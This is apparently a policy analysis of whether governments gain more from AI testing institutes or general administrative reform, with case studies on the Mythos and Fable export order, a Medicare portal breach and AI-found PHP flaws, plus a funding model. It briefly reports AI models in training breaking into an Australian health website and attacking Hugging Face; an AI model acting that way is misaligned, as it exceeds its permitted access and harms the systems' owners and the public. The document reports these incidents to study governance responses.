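### The order against Mythos and Fable

The best test of CAISI's influence came in June, when the US government forced an American company to withdraw a leading model for the first time. Anthropic had just released two versions of the same system. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for selected organisations, had fewer restrictions.

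Officials were already annoyed with Anthropic. They had approved its list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then learned that about 50 more had received access, including a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of ties to China. Two White House officials gave this account in *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust — and then its flagship product*, a Washington Post story carried by The Spokesman-Review. A person close to Anthropic disputed parts of it and said the company had not withheld the telecoms company's name.

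On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned the administration that users could get around Fable's safeguards. The next day Wiles, Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others met about the model. Some of them then joined three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that they had misunderstood the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Anthropic would not withdraw the model voluntarily, and the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

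The Commerce Department let some trusted American firms and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look harder for security risks, to cooperate on safeguards for future models and to tell the government about malicious use, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, and it seems to have tested the model a few days before it. Fall had a briefing on what the model could do, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic on the Monday after the order. Yet Transformer concluded that the centre's tests had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers fought out among themselves. The same happened soon afterwards, when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

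The government therefore had expertise and authority, but it had no procedure to ensure that the expertise informed its decisions, such as a rule that no official may restrict a model before reading the testing centre's assessment. Anthropic argued that models already on the market could do the same thing, and at least one security researcher who saw the work thought it was ordinary defensive research. CAISI tests models side by side, so it could have checked the company's claim within days. Anthropic and its critics would still have disagreed about how much risk to accept, but they could have started from the same facts.

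A testing centre would have been much less help in finding out who had access to Mythos, or whether a Korean company had worrying owners, which is a job for export officials and investigators. A simple requirement to report new recipients within 24 hours might have prevented the loss of trust that made officials so quick to act. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the controls on the company's reaction to the concerns, which suggests that the dispute was partly about the company's conduct, not just what the model could do.

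The episode also shows a weakness in ordinary regulatory authority. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, is an experienced regulator with broad powers. But Congress designed those powers for goods, files and technical data that move from one person to another. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a model such as Mythos stays on servers in the United States while people abroad use it. Export controls could sort those users only by nationality, not by whether they were careless or dangerous.

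The letter imposing the order was never made public, so outsiders know its scope and reasons mainly through people with an interest in the dispute. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned that one-off decisions like this can become a rule that nobody drafted or debated. Administrative reformers would recognise the problem. Published criteria and a written record of reasons would have cost very little and been as useful as more testers.

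Officials deserve some credit for issuing the order within about a day of the warning. If Fable had been as dangerous as they feared, a slower and more careful process could have done harm. The voluntary system meant to handle such cases was still in its 60-day design period. With that system in place, the government could perhaps have been both quick and well informed.

### The Medicare portal

When OpenAI's model broke into the Australian health statistics website, a Medicare portal, the Australian government had trouble finding out about it. Both the disclosure and the response were slow.

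More testing before release would not have caught this, because the model was still in training and institutes mostly see models when they are nearly finished. Australia had planned to open an AI safety institute in early 2026, but a new institute with no right to information from an American company could hardly have learned of the breach before the company chose to reveal it.

Two other things might have helped. One is good ordinary security, with monitoring tools that detect an intruder on a minor website and staff who notice and know whom to call. That would also help against human hackers, so it belongs with general competence. The other is a legal duty to report. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets a five-day limit for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. A European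 official could therefore have cited a rule, though it covers reporting to the EU and would not have guaranteed a call to Canberra.

A reporting duty costs a government almost nothing in salaries, although a legislature must pass it and somebody must read the reports. A specialist body would be useful here, because a health department that receives such a report may not understand how a model in training could have reached its website or whether it could happen again. Without the duty, neither an institute nor a well-run department knows there is anything to investigate.

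### The PHP flaw

In August 2026, the security firm Calif found two flaws in PHP that had existed for more than a decade. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit that OpenAI had paid for. Wiz, which Google owns, found the same flaws independently some weeks later, also with AI models. The Korea Times reported both discoveries in *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026).

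The firms told PHP's volunteer developers privately so that they could prepare a fix before attackers learned of the flaw. KSL's *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw* reported that OpenAI led a group of companies that spent about two months on protections. The details leaked on Tuesday 20 October, a day before the fix was due. By the time it came out on Wednesday, American time, many governments had decided to switch sites off and repair them later.

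The French cyber agency asked for local government websites to go offline, including that of the Paris police. The Dutch government's information portal and several hospital websites went offline, and a Danish IT company called Kombit shut down several services. The Finnish government's website was only partly available. The US National Security Agency and the FBI gave the same advice, to update at once or disconnect.

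Accounts of the damage conflict. Eastern Eye reported that nobody had yet seen a successful attack. But according to Mint's *Why a PHP bug is a business risk*, Amazon's security chief said that his team had detected an attempt on 17 October, before the leak, and that attackers were "broadly" exploiting the flaws by the day of the fix. Amazon's first example was an attack on a decoy set up to attract hackers. The two reports may describe different stages, since attempts can be common before anyone confirms a real break-in.

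In the published accounts of this episode, private firms supplied the specialist knowledge to find the flaws and help prepare the defences, and none of the AI institutes has a leading part. The government bodies that mattered most were cyber agencies, an older kind of specialist body. Departments already knew these agencies and were used to following their advice. Local governments, for example, already knew the French agency when it asked them to disconnect their sites.

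After the warning, the outcome depended on ordinary competence. Each department needed a list of its websites, a record of the software on each, and someone with permission to change that software the same day. Many organisations could not simply install the fix. The internet research company Censys counted about 2.6 million servers that reported their version of PHP, and 1.5 million of them ran a version with no available fix. Their owners had put off routine upgrades for years, and a testing institute cannot do those upgrades for them.

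However, the shutdowns are poor evidence of which governments were well run. A careful department might disconnect as a precaution, while a careless one might stay online because nobody had noticed the warning. Of the three episodes, PHP gives the most support to broad administrative reform, but even there the value of good administration depended partly on specialists finding the flaws early. If criminals had found them first, even a department with perfect records would have had no fix to install and no reason to look for one.

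### Would events have gone differently without them?

Nobody has seen the same crisis unfold with and without an AI institute, so any estimate of the three bodies' value rests on guesses about what others would have done. Calif and Wiz found the same PHP flaws within weeks of each other, which suggests that skilled outsiders with good models often reach the same result. If the British institute had not reported flaws to developers, private testers might have found some of them a little later. They might not have found others, especially where a judgement about weapons depends on secret information.

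Comparing Britain with the United States does not settle the matter either. Britain's institute has more money and more influence, but it also has friendlier ministers, steadier leadership and links to the intelligence services, any of which could explain its influence. Its political task is also easier, because most of the companies it examines are foreign, so British ministers can heed its warnings without restraining a national champion.

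CAISI's history is a slightly better comparison, because the country and the companies stay the same. In 2025 its testers found flaws and OpenAI fixed them in a day. In 2026 its funding rose with the loan, and it still had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But its influence fell after the White House removed its director, stopped its reports and made the decisions elsewhere. The centre also lost staff that year, which could account for some of the decline, but the order of events makes politics the more likely cause. Doubling its budget in April would probably not have got it into the meeting on 12 June.

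Advice without authority can work well when a company wants help or a minister wants to listen, but the adviser has little protection when either loses interest. Authority may not be enough by itself, as the Commerce Department showed when it used a strong power with little regard for its own experts. The European office might eventually show whether one body can both test models and act on the results, but it has to build up its testing first.

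Outsiders cannot now judge the American centre's influence because of the secrecy around it. The public may hear that the White House has delayed a dangerous model without learning that the centre's staff persuaded it to, and will hear nothing if officials ignore the staff's advice. A congressional committee could still find out by questioning the staff behind closed doors about what they recommended before each decision.

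## How much money and knowledge government can absorb

CAISI needed more than money to influence the order against Mythos and Fable. Even so, some members of Congress want to increase its budget tenfold, and Britain has promised its own institute another £120m. How much good this money can do depends on absorptive capacity in both senses: how much money a testing body can spend well, and how much of its knowledge other officials can use.

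### What officials need to know already

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a company can use outside knowledge only if it already knows something related. They began with how individuals learn, noting that students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Similarly, companies that do their own research are better at using research from elsewhere.

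Suppose the UK AI Security Institute tells a transport ministry that a new model can carry out a 32-step attack on a company's network, which according to The Star would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Somebody in the ministry has to recognise that this matters for railway signals as well as office computers, and understand the test well enough to ask whether anyone was defending the network. They then have to act on the finding, perhaps by making signalling contractors install security fixes within two days instead of thirty. The institute's testers can explain the test, but they don't know who maintains the signals or what the contract allows.

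Cohen and Levinthal thought that companies could not quickly buy inside knowledge by hiring people or paying consultants, because much of it is unwritten and people learn it by working in the organisation. They cite research that found long delays before new technical staff fitted in. An organisation therefore needs some people who understand both the technology and its business.

Many organisations rely on a gatekeeper, a person who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues. In government, a chief scientific adviser often does this. But colleagues who lack any background in the subject will not understand the explanation. A single gatekeeper also works badly when a technology changes fast and nobody can predict which team will need the next piece of information. Cohen and Levinthal advised companies in that position to put a wide range of staff in touch with outside sources.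 AI fits this description, since the PHP flaws mattered to whoever ran a website and export officials had to deal with the Fable dispute. A central institute therefore needs people in many departments who can understand its work.

An organisation that stops investing in a fast-moving field may miss the signs that it should start again, while catching up becomes more expensive. Cohen and Levinthal called this "lockout". A department in this position will not ask for AI experts because it cannot see why it needs them. A treasury that invites bids for AI training will therefore hear mostly from departments that already have some expertise. It might do better to pick the departments itself, starting with those responsible for power, hospitals and banks.

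The theory is about companies, and the evidence for it is indirect. Cohen and Levinthal tested whether companies' research spending responded to how much there was to learn and how hard it was to learn, but did not measure how well companies used what they learned. The problem is probably worse in government, because a department can ignore a good report for years without losing customers, as a company might.

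### When extra money buys less

Economists who study foreign aid use absorptive capacity to explain why additional aid can achieve less than earlier aid. *Aid absorption* (Haider, 2018) reviewed this research for the British government. A country's first aid money tends to fund work that its officials are ready to do. Later money needs more trained staff and managers than the country has, so each extra pound achieves less. Beyond some point, more money can do harm by taking up officials' time and creating more room for waste and corruption.

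Renzio (2005) reported in *Increased Aid Absorptive Capacity* that most studies put this point between 15% and 45% of a country's GDP. That range is too wide to help a donor much. Haider adds that many of the estimates count emergency relief, which goes to countries already in trouble and so makes large amounts of aid look harmful. None of these percentages applies to a testing institute, which may get all its money from government.

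But shortages of staff and managers do affect an institute. If a unit of 20 experienced testers gets money for 20 more, and each tester spends one day a week interviewing and training recruits, the unit loses a fifth of its testing until the recruits can contribute. If it gets money for 60 more at once, interviewing and training might take three days a week, and the unit would do less than half its usual testing.

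The speed of an increase therefore matters as well as its size. Renzio expected returns to fall sooner when aid grew faster. Haider cites a study of public investment in which projects begun during a rapid expansion were less likely to succeed, though the effect was fairly small. In some cases, training ministry staff raised absorptive capacity by as much as 100% in two or three years.

The simplest measure is the money a body has spent divided by the money it was offered. It is crude, since a body that wasted everything would get a perfect score. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) reports that the British institute's parent department spent £735.5m less than its estimate. That underspend is about eleven times the institute's annual budget, but most of the department's money goes to research and other programmes, so it does not show that the institute left anything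 unspent. A funder should ask the institute how much of its own budget it spent and how many posts it has been unable to fill.

### Hiring at the British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has grown quickly. An early version of its website listed "over 30" technical staff. By the spring of 2026 the institute had more than 100, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026).

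Most technical offers at the AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of an ordinary civil service salary and a "technical talent allowance", according to its *Careers* page. The institute also pays 28.97% of the basic salary into a pension. The top of the range is about $195,000, and ordinary US federal salaries stop a little below $200,000, so higher pay is probably not the main reason the British institute has hired more people than CAISI.

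The institute's hiring process is not especially short either. Technical applicants send a CV and a statement, take one or two skills tests and attend two to four interviews. But the institute has more freedom over whom it hires than most of the civil service, because it can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. Its other staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules.

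It has also tried a quicker way to approve posts, called "Class Approvals", which keeps the normal standards for interviews and oversight. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, described the scheme in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. He thought that some well-meant civil service practices, such as hiding applicants' names and using standard interview panels, make it harder to spot rare technical talent. For example, a panel can't easily look up a researcher's publications without knowing her name.

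Security clearance is a harder limit. The standard level usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who arrives from San Francisco can start testing a model's hacking ability immediately, but may have to wait years to see secret information about weapons. Extra money for salaries therefore adds general testers much sooner than people who can work with such information.

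The AI Security Institute also has to replace people who leave. In June 2026 it listed Geoffrey Irving as its chief scientist, but by November its careers page listed him as a former chief scientist. If staff stay two years on average, an institute of 100 people has to recruit 50 a year to remain the same size, and an institute of 200 has to recruit 100.

But the institute can spend money on more than hiring. A hundred technical staff on £105,000, the middle of the pay range, would cost £10.5m a year, about a sixth of the £66m budget. Even if pensions, taxes and support staff doubled this, two-thirds of the budget would remain for computing, contracts and grants. Its Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend, supports 60 projects with £27m from the institute and its partners. Its Challenge Fund offers another £5m in grants of up to £200,000 each,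 according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

Grants are easier to increase than staff, but the institute's staff still have to choose the projects and understand the results. Much of the expertise also stays with the universities and companies that receive the money, so officials cannot easily call on it in an emergency.

If the new £120m lasts three years, the institute's annual budget will rise by about 60%. That looks manageable for a body that has already tripled its technical staff.

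### The $100 million question

Congress has discussed a much larger increase. The House science committee held a hearing in July 2026, a day after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Jay Obernolte asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, whether CAISI had enough money. Kratsios said the centre would benefit from more. He said that testing experts could easily earn more in industry, and that he wanted an organisation able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty".

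Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need nearly $100m a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It had received $10m for 2026, the same as in the two previous years, and his bill would allow $20m. When he withdrew his amendment for $100m in June, he said nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

Part of the $100m would pay for new work. Obernolte and Lori Trahan's longer draft bill, which would authorise the same sum, would also have CAISI license private auditors. Licensing takes lawyers, inspectors and administrators, who are easier to find than people who can test a frontier model. The smaller increase, to $20m, would let CAISI do much the same as now, "a little bit better, and a little bit more", Charlie Bullock told Transformer.

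Transformer reported that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI has about 30 people. With this year's $15m, CAISI has about $500,000 per person, compared with about $880,000 per technical employee at the British institute. At those rates, $100m would pay for between about 115 and 200 people.

A budget of $100m is not obviously too large for CAISI. The British institute is the best evidence that a testing body can spend about that much usefully. Its budget is worth about $88m a year, and developers have fixed flaws that it found. Britain's Vaccine Taskforce also grew from nothing to more than 150 people within a year, though it borrowed many of them from other parts of government.

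It is much less certain that CAISI could get there quickly. After the White House's interventions in 2026, a researcher who gives up most of her pay for public service may want assurance that she can do the work and that somebody will read it. More money would not provide that assurance, and without it posts could stay empty at any salary the government can offer.

Caleb Watney's proposal of about $84m gives Obernolte's figure little independent support, because Watney chose a sum close to what Britain plans to spend. Neither figure is based on a public list of the tests CAISI would run and the staff they would require. Congress could ask for such a list before deciding.

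Aid economists often recommend raising funding in stages. CAISI might get $40m in the first year, $70m in the second and $100m in the third, with each increase depending on whether it had filled its posts. But legislators tend to find money for AI safety just after a scare, and they may have lost interest by the third year. Congress could avoid this problem by approving the whole sum at once and letting CAISI spend it over several years. The centre would then have time to hire carefully, although a later Congress might take back the unspent money.

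### The rest of the civil service

Ordinary government can absorb far larger sums. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT Main Estimate memorandum 2026 to 2027* (2026) puts the department's administration budget at £410.7m, up £76.7m from the year before. The increase alone is larger than the AI Security Institute's whole annual budget. The Treasury also gave the Government Digital Service, which runs the government's website and other shared online services, an extra £117.2m for running costs. A £10m foundation grant for general administration would cover about nine days of the department's administration budget.

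But ordinary departments are also short of skilled people. Digital and data specialists made up 3.6% of the civil service in March 2021 and 5.2% in March 2025, according to the department's annual report. The government wants 10% by 2030, but at the recent pace the share would reach about 7%. Meeting the target would take roughly 24,000 more specialists, about 240 times the institute's technical staff, in a civil service of half a million. In 2025–26 the department raised its rating of how likely it was to lack the skills it needs from "possible" to "likely", though it expected the effect to be less serious than before.

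Central rules can also push departments to spend money in ways that leave them with little knowledge. Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) reports that Emran Mian, the department's most senior official, told MPs that replacing temporary workers with permanent staff would require changes by the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. One example was exempting training schemes for new recruits from limits on staff numbers. A department with more money and the same limit will tend to hire more contractors, who may do good work but take what they have learned with them when they leave.

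Small sums can still help if they change how a department spends its own money. A grant could pay staff to write and test an exemption like the one Mian asked for, to try Class Approvals in a few ordinary departments, or to rewrite the kind of purchasing rule that made cloud computing so hard for Jez Humble to buy.

A cheap tool can help many departments too. The science and technology department built Consult, software that uses AI to sort responses to public consultations. The department says Consult matches human accuracy and estimates that it saved £200,000 and 2,418 hours of staff time on three consultations. At that rate, using it on a hundred similar consultations would save nearly £7m. The department produced these figures for its own product, so an outside check would be worth paying for before every department adopted it.

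North Carolina's new hiring system is another good use for a small grant because the legislature had already asked to replace the old one. When Jennifer Pahlka spoke to ChinaTalk, the Recoding America Fund had raised less than $7m for each year of its six-year life. That can pay for good designers in several states that have already decided to change, but it would be far too little to run a hiring system in any of them.

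### Experts inside departments and regulators

Governance funding can also place experts in the departments and regulators that already have authority. Britain tried this on a small scale in February 2024, when the government announced £10m to prepare regulators for AI through training, research and practical tools (*UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*). A year earlier, it had given ten times as much to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, although the taskforce, unlike the regulators, had no legal powers.

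Tarran (2024) reported in *£10m for UK regulators to 'jumpstart' AI capabilities* that critics had already accused the government of being too slow to equip its regulators. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, gave no details when asked how the money might improve regulation, according to IAPP's *With whitepaper response, UK takes more hands-off AI approach*. There seems to be no public evaluation of the fund, so nobody can say whether it was too small, badly used or quite effective for its size.

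If ten regulators had shared the £10m equally, each could have hired ten experts for one year or two for five years, at £100,000 per expert per year. Those hired for one year would have left just as they began to understand the regulator's business. Cohen and Levinthal's argument supports the longer appointments, since experts need time to learn which findings matter to the organisation and who can act on them.

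The United States relies more on fellowships. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973. TechCongress does the same with technologists, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service specialises in AI and other emerging technologies. A fellow usually stays for a year or two. The host office gets an expert at little or no cost, and some fellows go on to permanent jobs in government.

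These programmes mostly measure their success by how many people they place and what those people do next. That shows whether a fellowship attracts talent to government, but not whether the host office made better decisions. Offices that ask for a technical fellow are likely to be more interested in technical advice already, so comparing them with other offices would overstate the programme's effect.

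A lottery would give a fairer test. A funder with 20 fellows could invite 40 offices to apply, choose 20 at random and compare the two groups after a year. Researchers could count how often each office asked for a testing body's findings and check whether its staff could explain them correctly. The test would cost little more than the fellowships.

Private funding may also give donors influence over policy. Horizon's placements drew criticism in 2023 because its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, had strong views on AI policy and some of the host offices were helping to write that policy. Publishing who pays each fellow and drawing money from several donors with different views would help. Governments that can afford to should pay for such experts themselves.

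The indirect evidence suggests that placing experts in an office leads decision-makers to act more often on what specialists find. Cohen and Levinthal cite research showing that companies developed products faster when their teams worked on overlapping schedules and had direct contact, liaison staff and joint projects. Some Japanese companies moved researchers into marketing or manufacturing for several years so that they would understand both kinds of work. The contrast between Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister, and CAISI's Chris Fall supports the same conclusion, though Leung may be influential because the prime minister already wanted her advice.

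An expert cannot make an unwilling minister act, but she can make sure that a willing one understands a test result the same afternoon. That could matter a great deal in an emergency that lasts a day.

One expert is not enough if nobody around her can follow what she says. Training can help, and it is cheap. A course that Wallich and a colleague developed at the AI Security Institute has reached more than 400 people in the civil service. That is fewer than one in a thousand civil servants, but enough for 20 in each of 20 departments. A short course will not turn them into testers, and Cohen and Levinthal warned that brief exposure to a subject does little to help people absorb more of it later. The course would work better in departments that also had a resident expert to answer questions afterwards.

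## Comparing the two at the margin

A funder with another £10m needs to know what that money would add under each option, which economists call comparing options at the margin. The answer can differ greatly from how valuable testers or well-run departments are overall, because a government that already has good testers gains little from a few more. A small model makes the comparison easier. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real government.

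Let S be the chance that a government correctly understands an AI crisis, and G the chance that it then acts adequately. Money for a specialist body mainly raises S, and money for broad administrative reform mainly raises G. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, proposes working out what information the government needs to detect an urgent threat, which would raise S. It also proposes plans for quickly halting a dangerous system, for example by shutting down a data centre, and these plans would raise G. The model starts when a crisis does, so it leaves out prevention, which the study treats as a separate task.

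### When a response needs both

Suppose a government succeeds only if it both understands the crisis and acts well. Understanding and acting well are then complements, and the chance of success is S × G. A 2026 commentary on the news site Federal News Network takes roughly this view in its title, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*.

Suppose a grant would raise S by ΔS if given to the specialist body, or G by ΔG if spent on reform. The specialist grant adds ΔS × G to the chance of success and reform adds S × ΔG, because success requires the government both to understand what is happening and to act on that understanding. Reform is therefore the better choice when ΔG/ΔS is greater than G/S.

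One hypothetical country has weak testers, with S at 0.3 and G at 0.5. Another has excellent testers but weak departments, with S at 0.9 and G at 0.2. A specialist grant would raise S by 0.10 in either country.

In the country with weak testers, the grant raises the chance of success from 0.15 to 0.20, and reform would have to raise G by 0.167 to match it. In the country with weak departments, the grant raises the chance of success only from 0.18 to 0.20, and reform could match it by raising G by 0.022. The required increase is so small because most of the testers' findings go unused there. The grant raises S by 11%, from 0.9 to 1.0, so reform needs to raise G by only 11% to have the same effect.

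### When either can do the job

A strong unit can sometimes bypass weak departments, as the vaccine units partly did in 2020. In that case, S becomes the chance that the specialist unit could deal with the crisis by itself, and G the chance that ordinary departments could. The government fails only if both fail, so the chance of success is 1 − (1 − S)(1 − G), which makes the unit and the departments substitutes.

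Better testers help only in crises that the departments would have mishandled, so the specialist grant adds ΔS × (1 − G). Reform adds ΔG × (1 − S), so it is the better choice when ΔG/ΔS is greater than (1 − G)/(1 − S).

| Illustrative country | S | G | Rise in G needed if both are necessary | Rise in G needed if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak testers | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.071 |
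| Weak departments | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.022 | 0.800 |

The last two columns lead to opposite conclusions. If the specialist unit can bypass weak departments, reform in the country that has them would have to raise G from 0.2 to 1.0, making the departments perfect, to match the specialist grant. Poor general government is therefore a reason to fund reform if a response needs both the unit and the departments, but a reason to fund the unit if it can manage alone.

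Engineers meet the same reversal when they decide which part of a machine to improve. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) gives the example of three independent parts that work 95%, 99% and 96% of the time. If the machine needs all three, improving the 95% part helps most. If any one of them can keep it running, improving the 99% part helps most, five times as much as the same improvement to the 95% part. In that case a part matters only when the other two have failed, and this is most likely for the 99% part because the other two are the weakest.

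Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) apply the same arithmetic to extreme risks in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. They describe three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving if it does. Extinction requires all three to fail, so halving the chance of failure at any layer halves the total risk. They advise asking which of these chances a funder could halve most often, and warn that a chance of failure close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. In the country with weak departments, raising S from 0.9 to 0.95 halves the unit's chance of failure, while reform would have to raise G from 0.2 to 0.6 to halve the departments' chance.

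They also conclude that a large budget should be spread across all three layers, because returns fall as each one improves. A small budget may run out before a second layer is worth funding. By the same reasoning, a treasury would usually fund both testers and reform, while a small foundation might do better funding only one.

### Which assumption fits a crisis

The right assumption depends on how much of the job the specialist unit can do on its own. When a testing institute reports a flaw, the developer can fix it without help from a transport ministry or a tax office. Responding to an emergency like the PHP flaws, however, requires both good advice and capable departments.

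A funder who expects some crises of each kind can combine the two formulas. If half the crises need both and half need only one, and S and G have the same values in each kind, reform wins whenever ΔG is larger than ΔS, because the starting levels cancel out. If 80% of crises need both, reform in the country with weak departments has to raise G by only 0.043 to match the specialist grant. If 20% do, it has to raise G by 0.26. The share of crises that a specialist unit could handle alone therefore deserves more of a funder's attention than the exact values of S and G.

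### Whether reform arrives in time

Reform helps in a crisis only if it takes effect beforehand. Let q be the chance that it does. When a response needs both testers and departments, reform adds q × S × ΔG, so the lower q is, the more reform must raise G to be the better use of money. With q at 0.5, the country with weak testers needs a reform that would raise G by 0.333, twice as much as before. If q is below one third, no reform can be the better use of money there, because even perfect departments would not make up for the risk of delay.

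The specialist team may be late too, so a funder should compare the two delays. Suppose that a reform takes four years, about as long as New Jersey waited for its new unemployment application, and a new testing team takes one. Suppose also that the chance of a first crisis is 20% each year. The team would then have an 80% chance of being ready in time, and the reform a 41% chance. That difference roughly doubles the targets, to 0.33 in the country with weak testers and 0.043 in the country with weak departments.

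A reform that comes too late for the first crisis can still help with the next one. The calculation therefore undervalues reform if funders expect a series of crises, but is about right if they fear one that would leave no chance to recover.

### Benefits outside AI

The likelihood and severity of a crisis do not affect the comparison if a funder counts only the benefits for governing AI, because higher stakes raise the value of both options equally. They do matter if the funder also counts the ordinary gains from reform, such as faster benefit payments or cheaper purchasing.

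Suppose that a badly handled crisis would cost £10bn more than a well-handled one. In the country with weak testers, the specialist grant adds 0.05 to the chance of success, worth £500m on average. A reform that raises G by 0.05 adds 0.015, worth £150m. Ignoring delays, the reform would be better if it brought more than £350m of benefits outside AI, the amount a government would save by paying 1% less for £35bn of purchases. If bad handling would add £100bn to the cost of the crisis, those other benefits would have to exceed £3.5bn.

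People who worry most about catastrophe should therefore give less weight to reform's everyday benefits. A treasury should count them in full because it answers to everyone who uses public services. A foundation whose donors gave money to reduce the risks of AI may reasonably count only the benefits for governing AI.

### Willingness to act

The model so far assumes that ministers want to act. Let W be the chance that they do. The chance of success is then W × S × G when a response needs both. Including W lowers the gains from testers and reform by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is better.

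The ranking can change if the spending itself makes ministers more willing to act. Suppose W is 0.4 in the country with weak departments, so the chance of success is 0.072. Raising S to 1.0 would increase that chance to 0.08, but if the testers' findings instead raised W to 0.6, it would increase to 0.108. Where testing is already good, a testing body may do more by convincing ministers than by learning more about models.

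Something like this may have happened in Britain in November 2026. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* In late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, to take services offline. The AI Security Institute also wrote to Burnham that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that AI companies had come much closer to systems that improve themselves without people, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

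On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was near a dangerous tipping point. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The review is a step towards better general administration, so a specialist body's warning may have helped to raise G as well as W.

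The letter's contribution is hard to judge because the attack happened at about the same time. The Week also quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who credited both the letter and the attack. The letter is also weak evidence for giving the institute more money, because the October Budget had promised it another £120m only a month before, too late to have paid for much of the expertise behind the letter. Extra money would raise W only if it led to warnings that the existing staff could not have given.

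American politicians have also seen serious AI incidents in 2026, and the United States has its own testing centre. Yet Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The comparison shows that a government can have both testers and incidents without becoming more willing to set limits. It cannot show what public warnings would have done in the United States, because the American centre had to stop publishing its assessments in June.

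### Money the government would have spent anyway

A grant adds less than it seems to if it pays for something the government would have paid for anyway. Its effect is then whatever the government does with the money it saves.

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends health charities, adjusts its estimates for the chance that another funder would pay if it did not. *The fungibility question* (2024) gives the example of a programme that provides children with medicine to prevent malaria. GiveWell puts the chance that another large malaria funder would pay instead at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. Partly because of this difference, it estimates that the programme does about 30 times as much good in Sokoto as giving people the same sum in cash, but only about 11 times as much in Togo.

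To adjust a grant for displacement, let d be the chance that someone else would have paid for the programme, and v the value of what they do with the money they save, as a share of the programme's value. The share of the grant that counts is (1 − d) + d × v. GiveWell puts v at about 14% for one of these funders, the Global Fund. With that figure, about 83% of a grant counts in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. Displacement alone would make Togo about half as good a choice as Sokoto. In the published estimates it is nearer a third, so other differences between the two places must matter.

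A foundation that funds more testing in Britain probably faces a high d. The Prime Minister's Office says the Budget put another £500m into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services, on top of £200m in the last Spending Review. A government spending at that rate would probably have paid for a few more testers itself. Few treasuries are eager to fund the rewriting of hiring rules, so reform may have a lower d. But a state that has already decided to replace its civil service system, as North Carolina has, might have hired consultants if the Recoding America Fund had not sent fellows.

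Suppose that d is 0.6 for testers and 0.2 for reform, and that v is 0.1 for both. Then 46% of the specialist grant and 82% of the reform grant count. In the country with weak testers, if a response needs both, the target for reform falls from 0.167 to 0.093.

Displacement also happens inside government. If a treasury gives a hospital £1m for cyber security, the hospital may cut its own spending on computer systems by the same amount. The treasury can require the hospital to maintain its own spending, but must then check that the hospital does so.

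A grant can also attract money that nobody would otherwise have spent, which GiveWell calls leverage. The model credits that AI companies have promised to Britain's biosecurity laboratory may be an example, if the companies would not have offered them without the laboratory. But if the Treasury would otherwise have bought the same computing, the credits partly replaced public money.

A funder also has to decide whose costs to include. GiveWell used to count every funder's costs equally and value donated goods at the price the donor could have sold them for (*Revisiting leverage*, 2018). By that method, the laboratory costs up to £300m, two-thirds of it in credits, and has to do three times as much good to justify its cost as it would if only the Treasury's money counted.

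### Putting the numbers together

A foundation could use the model to compare a grant for testers with one for reform in each country. Suppose the reform grant would raise G by 0.12 and the grant for testers would raise S by 0.10. The table uses the chances of arriving in time and the allowances for displacement given above, and leaves out benefits outside AI.

| Illustrative country | Assumption | Specialist grant adds | Reform grant adds |
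|---|---|---|---|
| Weak testers | A response needs both | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Weak testers | Either is enough | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| Weak departments | A response needs both | 0.007 | 0.036 |
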